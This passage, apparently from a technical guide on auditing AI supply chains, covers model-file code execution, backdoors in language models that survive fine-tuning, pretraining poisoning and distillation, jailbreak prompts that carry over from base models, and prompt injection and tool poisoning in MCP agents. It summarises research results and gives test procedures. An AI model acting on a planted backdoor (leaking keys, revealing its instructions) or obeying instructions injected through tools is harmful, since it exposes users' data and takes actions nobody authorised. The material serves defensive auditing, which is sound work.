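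A reference to a model does not prove that anyone loads it. The most referenced model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The researchers therefore examined 1,156 Python files more closely, excluding test files. They found 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model through a function to which the reported flaw could apply, and judged 553 of them unprotected. In 272 of these, the function had no protective setting, and in another 261 it had one that the developer had left out or turned off. The remaining 20 used TensorFlow or Keras, two other machine-learning frameworks.

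The 553 may include some safe cases, because a missing setting is not always dangerous. Since version 2.6, for example, PyTorch has by default restricted what a model file can do, so the auditor needs to know which version a program uses.

Turning on a protection may not be enough either. Keras has a safe mode meant to stop model files from running code, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that it did not cover an older file format. Google's security team told the researchers that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary, although the Keras maintainers extended it to the older format in version 3.11.3.

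### One flagged classifier and its 24 derived models

The clearest example in the study by Nguyen and colleagues is a sentiment classifier they call lxyuan/distilbert-student. It judges whether a text is positive or negative, and people have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. The database flagged its model file because opening the file could run code.

The paper identifies 594 references to the classifier in 449 repositories, and 82 hosted applications that used it. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, whose Hugging Face plugin refers to the classifier. The project publishes container images built from that code. For a company that installs such an image, the classifier is a dependency at depth two. The company may never have heard of it, and a list of the image's Python or JavaScript packages would not include any models.

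Developers had also fine-tuned the classifier into 24 other models, with 11,925 downloads between them. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the other 20 still used pickle. Scanners had not checked most of the 24, but they had issued warnings about the imports in several models' pickle files.

The authors suggest that the flaw may have spread to these models. The file format certainly spread, but this is weak evidence that harmful code did too. When developers fine-tune a model, they load its file, train the weights and save a new file. Harmful code in the original would run on their machine during loading, but saving the weights would not normally copy it into the new file. Flagged files also seem to be rarely inherited in the wider data. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged, although some of the other parents may not have been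 scanned.

An auditor who runs one of the 20 derived models should therefore inspect that model's own file. The developer who made it has a more urgent problem because they loaded the original model.

### What scan results can establish

A model may have no warning only because nobody has scanned it. Scans also cover only particular revisions. Protect AI's *nesaorg / distilbert-sentiment-encrypted-community-v1*, the scan record for another sentiment classifier, lists many revisions as "Never scanned", including one in which the publisher uploaded six files. An auditor has to match the scan to the exact revision the system loads, and record "not scanned" separately from "scanned, nothing found".

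Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, measured how common missing results are. They collected 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, 9,544 files in all. Hugging Face had labelled them as follows:

| Label | Pickle files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
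| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

The authors inspected all the files in the last two rows and found nothing malicious. Most of the 21 "unsafe" files were fine-tuned YOLO models. To rebuild part of the model, these files call getattr, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. The scanners treated getattr as a sign of danger because attackers can use it too. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, YOLO11 has the most derived models of any flagged model, so some of the exposure they count may come from false alarms.

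Scanners can also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven malicious files that stored pickle data where a machine-learning framework would find it but a scanner might not. All three failed to scan any of the files. One scanner also read two files containing a different attack and reported no problem with either.

The paper's own tool, DITTO, lets the framework locate the pickle data, then works through the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It keeps only the steps that lead to a suspicious operation, which reduced 258 recorded steps to two in one malicious file. It then uses a language model to judge whether the remaining steps look like normal loading. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly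 flagged about 25% of the harmless files in an earlier test on part of this collection.

Even a 0.7% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because malicious files are rare outside a test set. If 10 of 10,000 files were malicious, DITTO would flag those 10 and about 70 harmless ones, so only one warning in eight would be correct. PickleScan's error rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms. A warning is a good reason to examine the file, but an auditor should not record the system as affected based on a warning alone.

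### Flaws in files and flaws in weights

Changing a model's file format can remove harmful code but not harmful behaviour in the weights. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), a safetensors file consists of a simple header followed by data. Conversion doesn't change the weights, so if they contain a backdoor, the converted model will have it too.

The same study found that only 6.6% of models had adopted safetensors. *PickleBall* (2025) found that publishers who add a safetensors copy often leave the old pickle file beside it. A program might still load the pickle file, so the auditor should check which one it uses. In Transformers, setting `use_safetensors=True` prevents the library from loading the pickle version.

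How developers made the derived model determines whether the base model's file still matters:

| How developers made the model | Does the deployed system open the base model's file? | What happens to the base model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, saved as a complete model | No | Training changes them |
| Adapter, published separately | Yes | They stay the same, with the adapter's weights added |
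| Merging | No | They are combined with other models' weights |
| Quantisation | No | They are rounded to lower precision |
| Conversion to another format | No | They usually stay the same |

Adapters are the main exception among derived models. A system that uses a separate adapter normally also loads the base model's file, so harmful code in that file can run on the deployed machine. An auditor who scanned only the adapter's repository would miss it. Chen and colleagues count 427,475 fine-tuned models, including adapters. Adapters may account for more than half of these, since Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links for ordinary fine-tuning in a collection of about the same size.

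Custom loading code needs a separate check. Someone who fine-tunes a model may copy its code files into the new repository, and the copies will contain any flaw in the originals, even if the weights are in safetensors. Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where developers had loaded a flagged model with trust_remote_code=True, the setting that lets such code run.

An auditor tracing a flaw in a model's weights has to follow the lineage all the way back, because a derived model can keep its base model's flaw even though its weights file is new. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites evidence that prompts designed to attack a base model work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models do. It also cites a backdoor detection method that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. An organisation that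 has lost track of a model's parent may therefore find it harder both to learn that it is exposed and to test for the flaw.

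## Testing whether a base model's flaw survives derivation

A model's lineage shows which flaws it could have inherited, but an auditor has to test the model to find out which ones it has. In software, an unchanged package contains the same flaw in every installation, and the main doubt is whether anything calls the flawed code. A derived model has different weights from its base, so the flawed behaviour may have weakened, stayed the same or grown stronger.

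Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but only in ways that help with the new training data. If those data never contain a backdoor's trigger, training does not directly penalise the backdoor, so it fades only as a side effect of other changes. An adapter adds only a small correction, and quantisation rounds the weights, more coarsely at lower precision. In a merge, one parent's behaviour can be offset by how the other parents would respond to the same input.

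### Tests on popular models and their parents

Chen and colleagues measured three risks in popular Hugging Face models and in the models they came from. They scored each risk from 0 to 1, as the proportion of test cases in which the model failed:

| Risk | What counts as a failure | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model adds claims that the source text does not support | 10,000 news passages, scored with HHEM-2.1-Open |
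| Jailbreak | The model goes along with a harmful request | 520 from AdvBench |
| Prompt injection | The model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing | 4,900 across seven language tasks |

The study covers 105 links between a parent and a derived model, of which 75 are fine-tuning links. To choose the fine-tuning links, the authors took the 100 with the most combined downloads and dropped any in which either model lacked a prompt template. The table gives the median change from parent to derived model, with the range in brackets where the paper reports one. The ranges appear to exclude outliers.

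| Type of fine-tuning | Links | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapters and similar methods | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

Adapters left all three risks almost unchanged, apart from a few outliers in prompt injection. Full fine-tuning made prompt injection much more likely to succeed. A rise of 0.22 means about 1,080 more of the 4,900 attacks worked on the derived model than on its parent, so a team that relied on the parent's test results would badly underestimate the risk. The paper also warns that full fine-tuning often increases jailbreak risk, but its figures support this less well. Some models became much easier to jailbreak, but the median fell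 slightly.

The paper's formula for the hallucination score counts faithful passages, but its text describes a higher score as more hallucination. The formula is probably a mistake, but if it is correct, all the reported changes in hallucination have the opposite sign.

The quantisation tests compared four models at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight with their 16-bit originals. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly behaved like the originals. At lower precision, hallucination generally increased, especially in the two smallest models, which have 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, changed little. The paper's introduction says that jailbreaks also become more common at 2 bits, but in its results, jailbreak and prompt-injection success often fell suddenly at 2 bits. This may not make a model safer to use, because a model too damaged to follow ordinary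 instructions will also fail to follow harmful ones.

The remaining 18 links connect eight merged models to their parents. The merged models' scores were rarely close to the average of their parents' scores and tended towards the extreme score of one parent. For instance, two had hallucination rates near their better parent's, while a third nearly matched its worse parent's. Eight models are too few to predict which parent a merged model will resemble, so an auditor who has tested only one parent knows little about the merged model.

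All these models were chosen partly for their popularity, and obscure ones may behave differently. Nearly all the tests also cover a single derivation step. The researchers checked only six longer chains and report that the one-step patterns held in most cases.

The scores also describe a model's general tendency to fail, so they can't show whether a particular flaw survived. Suppose a base model fails on prompts A, B and C, and a model derived from it fails on C, D and E. The failure rate is the same, but two of the original flaws are gone and two new ones have appeared. An auditor responding to a warning about prompt A therefore has to test the derived model on prompt A.

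### Backdoors after further training

Researchers can follow a particular flaw by planting a backdoor and measuring how often its trigger still works after each round of training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this with three coding models in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. When the trigger appeared in a task, the backdoored model would write a command to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on clean examples of completed tasks and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. They also made a second version of each backdoor, strengthened before release to withstand this training.

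| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the backdoor grew stronger, because each figure comes from 100 trials and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

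The attacker's method can matter more than the amount of clean training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. After one round of clean fine-tuning, a simple backdoor's trigger kept 70% of its original success rate in one model, 5% in another and none in the third. The trigger of a backdoor designed to last kept its full success rate in all three, and at least 99% of it after a second round on mathematics and programming tasks.

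That second round included clean examples from the earlier task, a common way to stop a model from losing skills. When one model was trained without them, the durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and so did the model's accuracy on the earlier task. A developer who tries to preserve a model's abilities may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

Backdoors can also enter during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of web text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the success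 rate with one trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With another trigger, the rates after the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

Before this later training, the backdoor's success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent would work. The backdoor became visible only once fine-tuning taught the model that format. A clean test result for a base model therefore doesn't show that the models derived from it are free of backdoors.

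Less is known about how fast backdoors fade. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted several versions of a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. All of them worked almost every time at first. Continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened them, but at different speeds. One version lost strength faster than another early on, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength in the parent therefore poorly predicts its strength in a derived model. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

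Ordinary performance tests don't help find flaws that survive derivation. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that revealed a model's confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

### Attacks found on the base model

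A derived model can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. An attacker who can download the base model can search it for prompts that get past its safety training, then try them on a private model made from it.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this with eight released chat models and five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts found on a fine-tuned model's own parent worked better on it than prompts found on unrelated models. With a standard search method and 100 harmful requests, the share of prompts that worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned model averaged 9% to 40%, depending on the family. This is a third to just over half of what the same method achieved when run directly on the fine-tuned models. A stronger method, which used other models fine-tuned from the same parent to choose prompts likely to carry over, reached 63% to 89%.

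These percentages are lower than the survival rates because they also count prompts that never worked on the base model. If a search finds prompts that work on the base model for 60 of 100 requests, and 24 of those also work on the derived model, the paper's measure is 24%, while the survival rate is 24 in 60, or 40%. The survival rate is more useful for an audit, since the warning will usually concern a prompt already known to work on the base model.

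Developers may be able to reduce this kind of inheritance during fine-tuning. In speech recognition, *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that adding attacks built on the public base model to the training data protected against such attacks substantially better than standard adversarial training did.

### Traits passed on through distillation

Declared lineages rarely record distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher, but some flaws can pass through it.

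Whether they do depends partly on what the student learns from. In Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, which worked at least 99% of the time. The authors trained four students in four ways and measured how often each refused when the trigger appeared:

| What the student learned from | Average refusal rate with the trigger |
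|---|---|
| The teacher's number sequences | 1.1% |
| The teacher's written answers to ordinary prompts | 1.1% |
| The teacher's probabilities for each next token, on number sequences | 5.0% |
| The teacher's probabilities for each next token, on ordinary prompts | 57.5% |

The untrained students refused 0.75% of the time, so the text alone had passed on almost nothing. The individual results behind the last average range from 19% to 85.5%. These results are for the most successful of four triggers.

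Knowledge of test questions spread more easily. Other teachers were trained on questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and their students averaged higher GPQA scores with all four methods. Some of this gain did not come from the questions. One student's score rose from 26.3% to 29.8% after training on number sequences from such a teacher, but it also rose to 28.3% with a teacher that had not been trained on GPQA questions.

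A general loss of safety can pass through harmless-looking text too. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students on the teachers' answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. They compared each student with a control student, trained on answers from the same teacher before it was weakened:

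- share passed on = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − original teacher's unsafe rate)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful prompts, up from 4%. Its student did so for 60% and the control student for 6%, so the share passed on was 54 ÷ 88, or 0.61. With Llama-2, the flaw had to be severe in the teacher before much of it reached the student. The student's unsafe rate was only 5% when the teacher's was 45%, but rose to 25% when the teacher's was 94%.

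König and colleagues trained all their students with adapters, which may matter a great deal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students that pick up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences alone. The preference transferred only with adapters of certain sizes, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when tested with its training system prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt.

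Inspecting the training data may not be a reliable substitute for testing the student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour passed to students even after researchers had filtered the data. The actions in the remaining examples were, if anything, less risky than those in examples from an ordinary model. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, cite earlier work in which no tested check on the data could reliably detect or remove such a bias. Their own check compares the data with answers from a clean model. It scored 0.83 at identifying the topic of the bias when they knew which teacher the attacker had used, and 0.46 when they did not, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

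### Calculating with survival rates

The backward search gives only a yes or no for each system. For behaviour in model weights, an auditor can instead assign each derivation step a survival rate, the chance that a behaviour present before the step remains afterwards.

Testing whether a backdoor survived fine-tuning requires a threshold for how often it must work to count as present. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in the study by Zhan and colleagues worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in the three models. It therefore survived in all three if the threshold is 5%, but in only one if the threshold is 10%. The threshold should be lower for more serious harms, since a 7% chance of sending out passwords is probably unacceptable but a 7% chance of a rude answer may be acceptable.

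Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the survival rates of the steps on one path from the base model to the deployed one, and let *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on be the results for different paths:

- chance that the behaviour survives a path: *P* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ
- chance that it arrives by at least one of *k* independent paths: 1 − (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × … × (1 − *P*ₖ)

Suppose a support system runs two models that descend from the same flawed base. One answers customers and was fine-tuned and then quantised. If the survival rates for those steps are 0.5 and 0.9, this model has the flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The other summarises conversations and was fine-tuned twice, with survival rates of 0.5 and 0.4, so it has the flaw with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The chance that at least one of the two has the flaw is 1 − 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.56.

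These rates are invented. The experiments described above offer only rough guidance for choosing real ones, because most of them used deliberately planted flaws in a few fairly small models. Repeating the calculation with a low and a high value for each step is safer than relying on a single figure.

### When the calculation fails

The second formula is wrong if the paths share a step. Suppose both models in the example came from the same fine-tuned model, so the first step, with its survival rate of 0.5, happened only once. Neither model has the flaw unless it survived that step, in which case it reaches at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 instead of 0.56. When an auditor can't tell how the paths are related, the overall chance must lie between the larger of the two path probabilities and their sum, here 0.45 and 0.65.

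Survival at one step can also be related to survival at another step on the same path. If half of all backdoors are fragile and survive each step with probability 0.1, while the other half are durable and survive with probability 0.9, the average survival rate for one step is 0.5. Squaring that gives 0.25 for two steps, but the true rate is (0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 2 = 0.41, because most of the backdoors that survive the first step are durable. The rate for each later step should therefore be measured on models in which the flaw survived the earlier steps. In the coding models, for example, fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning then removed little of what remained.

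The second formula does not fit merging either. It treats each parent as a separate chance for the flaw to get through, so adding a parent can never lower the result. But in a real merge, a clean parent may suppress the flaw, and Chen and colleagues found that some merged models were close to their safer parent. A dependable figure therefore has to be measured on the merged model.

Finally, a survival rate cannot exceed 1, so it can't describe a risk that grows. Full fine-tuning increased prompt-injection success by a median of 0.22, and the pretraining backdoors became visible only after fine-tuning. For risks like these, an auditor should record the failure rate before and after each step and test the final model regardless of the base model's result.

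### Running the test

The basic test is to give the parent and the derived model the same inputs and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

1. Decide what counts as the behaviour and how often it would have to occur to matter.
2. Test the parent first. If the known trigger or prompt doesn't work there, the test may be faulty, and a negative result for the derived model would mean little.
3. Test the exact revision of the derived model that the system runs, with its adapter, quantisation, chat template and system prompt. Repeat the test with the parent's template and system prompt, in case the behaviour depends on them.
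4. Include matching inputs without the trigger, to measure how often the behaviour occurs anyway.
5. For an agent, examine the commands it writes without running them.

The number of trials depends on the question. To show that a behaviour occurs less often than some rate *p*, with 95% confidence and no occurrences at all, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) trials. To tell apart two rates, *p*₁ in the parent and *p*₂ in the derived model, each model needs about

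- *n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Aim | Trials |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 3% | 99 |
| Show that the rate is below 1% | 299 |
| Show that the rate is below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Tell 30% from 52% | 75 for each model |
| Tell 6% from 12% | 354 for each model |
| Tell 7% from 8% | about 10,900 for each model |

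Many of the experiments above used 100 prompts, enough to show that a backdoor is mostly gone but not completely gone. With 100 prompts, the 25% unsafe rate König and colleagues found in one student has a 95% confidence interval of 17.5% to 34.3%.

The trials should use different prompts, because repeating one prompt 300 times shows only how the model responds to that prompt. Repeating a prompt does help when an attacker can try many times, since even a low rate per attempt can be a practical danger. If a harmful command appears in 0.35% of attempts, it has about a 10.6% chance of appearing at least once in 32 independent attempts, close to the 10.5% that Hu and colleagues report for their weaker trigger after reinforcement learning.

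A negative result applies only to the triggers and conditions tested. In the 7-billion-parameter coding model, the backdoor worked in 20% of trials when the trigger appeared at a random point in the task, but in only 2% when it appeared at the earliest point. An auditor who tried only the earliest point might have missed the backdoor. If nobody knows the trigger, auditors can't run this test, and general safety benchmarks are unlikely to include the trigger by chance.

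More training can also change whether the flaw survives, so each new derived version needs its own test. If 300 different prompts produce no sign of the behaviour, the auditor should record "not detected, probably below 1%", along with the model revision, the trigger and the settings, instead of marking the system as "not affected".

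## Tracing a flaw through plugins and agent tools

Agents raise two problems that libraries and models do not. Text from one tool can change how the model uses another tool, even though neither depends on the other. Many tools also run on other companies' machines, where an auditor cannot list their packages.

### How an agent uses a tool server

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, describe the exchange between an agent and a tool server in five steps:

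1. The application connects to the server and receives a list of its tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool accepts. The application passes this list to the model.
2. The user gives the agent a task.
3. The model reads the task together with the tool descriptions, chooses a tool and writes the inputs for the call.
4. The application sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result, usually as text.
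5. The model reads the result, then either calls another tool or answers the user.

The model sees a tool's description but never its code, and these descriptions contain little about risk. Shi and colleagues examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 65% of descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, while 7% mentioned a security restriction.

Tool servers can run locally on the user's machine or remotely as web services. According to *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a local server runs under the user's identity and can read the user's files, but outsiders cannot reach it over the network. Anyone on the internet can send requests to a remote server unless its operator restricts access.

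### Packages, connections and influence

When an application uses a tool server, the server is at depth one and the server's packages are ordinary dependencies at depth two or more. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends keeping a bill of materials for every server and pinning the versions of the server and its dependencies.

Some packages appear at both depths. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identifies genuine tool servers on npm by assuming that each one depends on an MCP software development kit (SDK), a library that implements the protocol. Most applications that connect to servers use an official SDK too. If an SDK had a flaw, updating the application's copy would not fix the copies in its servers.

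The connection from an application to a server is also a dependency, but it comes from the application's configuration instead of its package list. A call-path check is of little use here because the application usually sends all of the model's tool calls through one general function, so a call graph cannot show which tools will run. Unless the logs show otherwise, an auditor should assume that the model may call any enabled tool.

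Tools influence each other through the model's context, the text that the model reads while it works. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that applications put tool descriptions and results into the same conversation without isolating the tools from each other. Suppose an agent has a weather tool and an email tool from different publishers. If the weather tool's description includes an instruction about sending email, the model may follow it, even though the email tool works as its developers intended and no code connects the two tools.

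A package graph has no equivalent of this link. When two libraries share a program, data passes between them only if someone has written code to pass it, and an auditor can look for that code. In an agent, the model's output determines where data goes and how it is used while the system is running, so an auditor has no import or declaration to find. The weather tool can influence the model even if the model never calls it, because the model receives the tool's description at the start. A tool from an honest publisher can also pass on harmful text, because a tool that reads web pages returns whatever text they contain.

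The protocol does not require this mixing, but it is a common design choice. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that MCP does not specify how much tool text an application shows the model, but that existing applications generally put all of it into the context.

### Counting influence links

If *n* tools share a context, each can influence how the other *n* − 1 are used, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Five tools give 20 pairs, even though no tool depends on another, and 20 tools give 380. If one server provides three of the five tools and another provides the other two, 12 of the 20 pairs are between servers. Those 12 probably matter most, because the tools in each of the other eight pairs share a publisher.

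These pairs change the harm that a flaw can do, but not whether the application is exposed. An application connected to a flawed server is exposed at depth one, however many other tools it has. A weather server may hold no passwords and have no access to files, but it may be able to use a tool that does through the model. An auditor should therefore judge a flawed tool by what all the tools in its context can do together.

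One agent's influence on another can also spread exposure between systems. If one agent writes a note in a shared ticket and a second agent reads it, text from the first agent's tools may reach a system that has never connected to those tools.

An influence link shows only a possible effect, just as a behaviour may or may not survive fine-tuning. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tested four models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks in which harmful text could enter through tool descriptions, a malicious server or an image. It counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls connected that text to a leak or an unauthorised action. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs, ranging from 22.6% for tool descriptions to 38.7% for images. The runs were designed as attacks, so these rates do not measure how often harm occurs in normal use. The models often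 ignored the harmful text, but not reliably enough to depend on.

Many applications may have no links between servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 80.9% of 341 client programs connected to a single server, according to Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, whose own study appears below. Tools from the same server can still influence one another, and any of them may return text written by outsiders.

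### Removing links

Suppose a support agent has five tools: a web reader, a ticket reader, a file search, an email sender and a database editor. Its developers can reduce the number of links in several ways:

| Change | Links that can lead to a tool call without a human check |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Switch off the database editor | 12 |
| Require approval for each email and each database change | 12 |
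| Put the web and ticket readers in one context and the other three tools in another | 8 |
| Use those two contexts and also require approval | 4 |

Switching off a tool removes the four links that lead to it and the four that lead from it. Developers can also keep a tool and narrow its permissions, for example by letting the email sender write only to the customer who opened the ticket. The model may still try to misuse the tool, but the attempt does less harm. The server should enforce the limit. Hao and Tan list relying on the agent to restrict itself among developers' common mistakes.

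Separate contexts work only if little text passes between them. If the context that reads web pages sends a written summary to the one that sends email, the summary may include harmful instructions from those pages. Passing a ticket number or a choice from a fixed list is much safer.

An approval step lets a person stop an action that a flaw has influenced, though it doesn't remove the influence. It only works if the person sees and reads the actual inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email. Some applications let the user permanently approve a tool with one click, after which its calls run unchecked.

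The number of links is only a rough guide, because some matter far more than others. In the example, the most serious are probably the four that run from the two readers, which bring in outside text, to the email sender and the database editor, which can act on it. Either separate contexts or approval would deal with all four, if the developers apply them properly.

To find out which links a system has used, an auditor needs records of its run. Hao and Tan propose a bill of materials for tool servers that lists each tool's description, its riskier inputs and the checks on them. They defined six kinds of mistake, four of which they could look for in this list. The other two, in which data from one tool or from an image ends up in another tool's inputs, showed up only in the recorded calls.

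### Finding the tool servers an application uses

For ordinary packages, a scanner can open a file with a known name, such as package.json, and compare its contents with a database of flaws. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers and found that neither step works well for tool servers.

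Among the applications whose method could be determined, 85.2% listed their servers in a file, but the file had no standard name. The most common name, mcp.json, appeared in only 30.7% of the projects that used a file, so a scanner looking for that name would find the list in about 26% of these applications. Looking for any configuration file with "mcp" in its name would raise this to about 59%. Another 14.8% of applications kept the list only in a database, which might be inside the user's browser. A few hardcoded the server's address or took it from the command that started the program.

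An organisation checking its own systems can do better by searching file contents as well as file names, and asking each team where it stores the list. For applications that people install themselves, such as coding assistants, the list may differ on every laptop.

Majeed and colleagues also write that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers. General databases contain only some of the flaws. Shi and colleagues searched for reported vulnerabilities in open-source tool servers and found 35 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They found another 18, about a third of the total, only in the issue pages of individual projects.

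Majeed and colleagues also looked at the controls on tool calls:

| Control | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Records at least some tool activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| Can require approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |
| Has neither switches nor approval | 20.0% |

In 62.8% of the applications, the model's request is enough to run any enabled tool. The study counted applications, not how much people use them, so the share of tool calls that go unchecked may differ. It covered public projects with at least ten stars, so commercial and internal systems may also differ. A language model assigned most of the labels, and it was right 96.5% of the time when the researchers checked 30 projects by hand.

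### Measured flaws in tool servers

Three studies differ considerably on how many tool servers have flaws. They differ most on tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's name or description.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the source code of open-source servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the entire public MCP registry and scanned every server whose code was available. In July 2026, Padilla sent test requests to live servers on the internet.

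| Study | Servers checked | Flagged for tool poisoning | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 5.5% | 7.2% had a general software vulnerability |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | none | 11.1% had a high-severity warning, or about 7.6% after correction |
| Padilla | 414 | 11.4% | 68 vulnerabilities confirmed by hand |

The studies probably disagree about poisoning partly because they counted different things. Padilla's category also includes servers that change their tool definitions during a session. Kraishan searched only for obvious wording and tried to exclude harmless uses of it, such as a description that warns against following hidden instructions.

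Kraishan's result of zero also supports a weaker limit than the paper reports. The paper puts the true poisoning rate below 0.027%, based on all 14,353 servers. But the poisoning check works on tool descriptions, and the scanner recovered those from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Using 4,238 in the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning still seems to be rare in the registry.

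Kraishan's study is the most informative about false alarms because it includes a manual check of 294 warnings. The sample contained equal numbers of each type of warning, and 56% were correct. Weighting the types by how many servers each affects raises that to about 68%. Warnings about a dependency with no fixed version were right 93% of the time, while those about command injection, where outside input can become part of an operating-system command, were right 17% of the time. Correcting for these false alarms reduces the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. One person did all the checking, so the corrections are uncertain.

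The most common problem in the registry was settings that could let strangers on the network use a server, found in 9.6% of servers, or 6.8% after correction. A server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of warnings, so popularity was not a useful guide to safety.

Padilla's 68 vulnerabilities are better established than the scan results because each passed a manual check. They don't show what share of servers have a flaw, since one server may have several. Padilla confirmed 640 of the more than 21,000 servers suggested by an internet-wide search, and left out those that rejected the test requests. The remaining 414 may therefore be less well protected than most. The study also excludes local servers.

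Padilla reports that 91.8% of servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, but many of these used another method, such as an access key. Only one scan counted the servers that required no credentials at all, which were 106 out of 464, or 23%.

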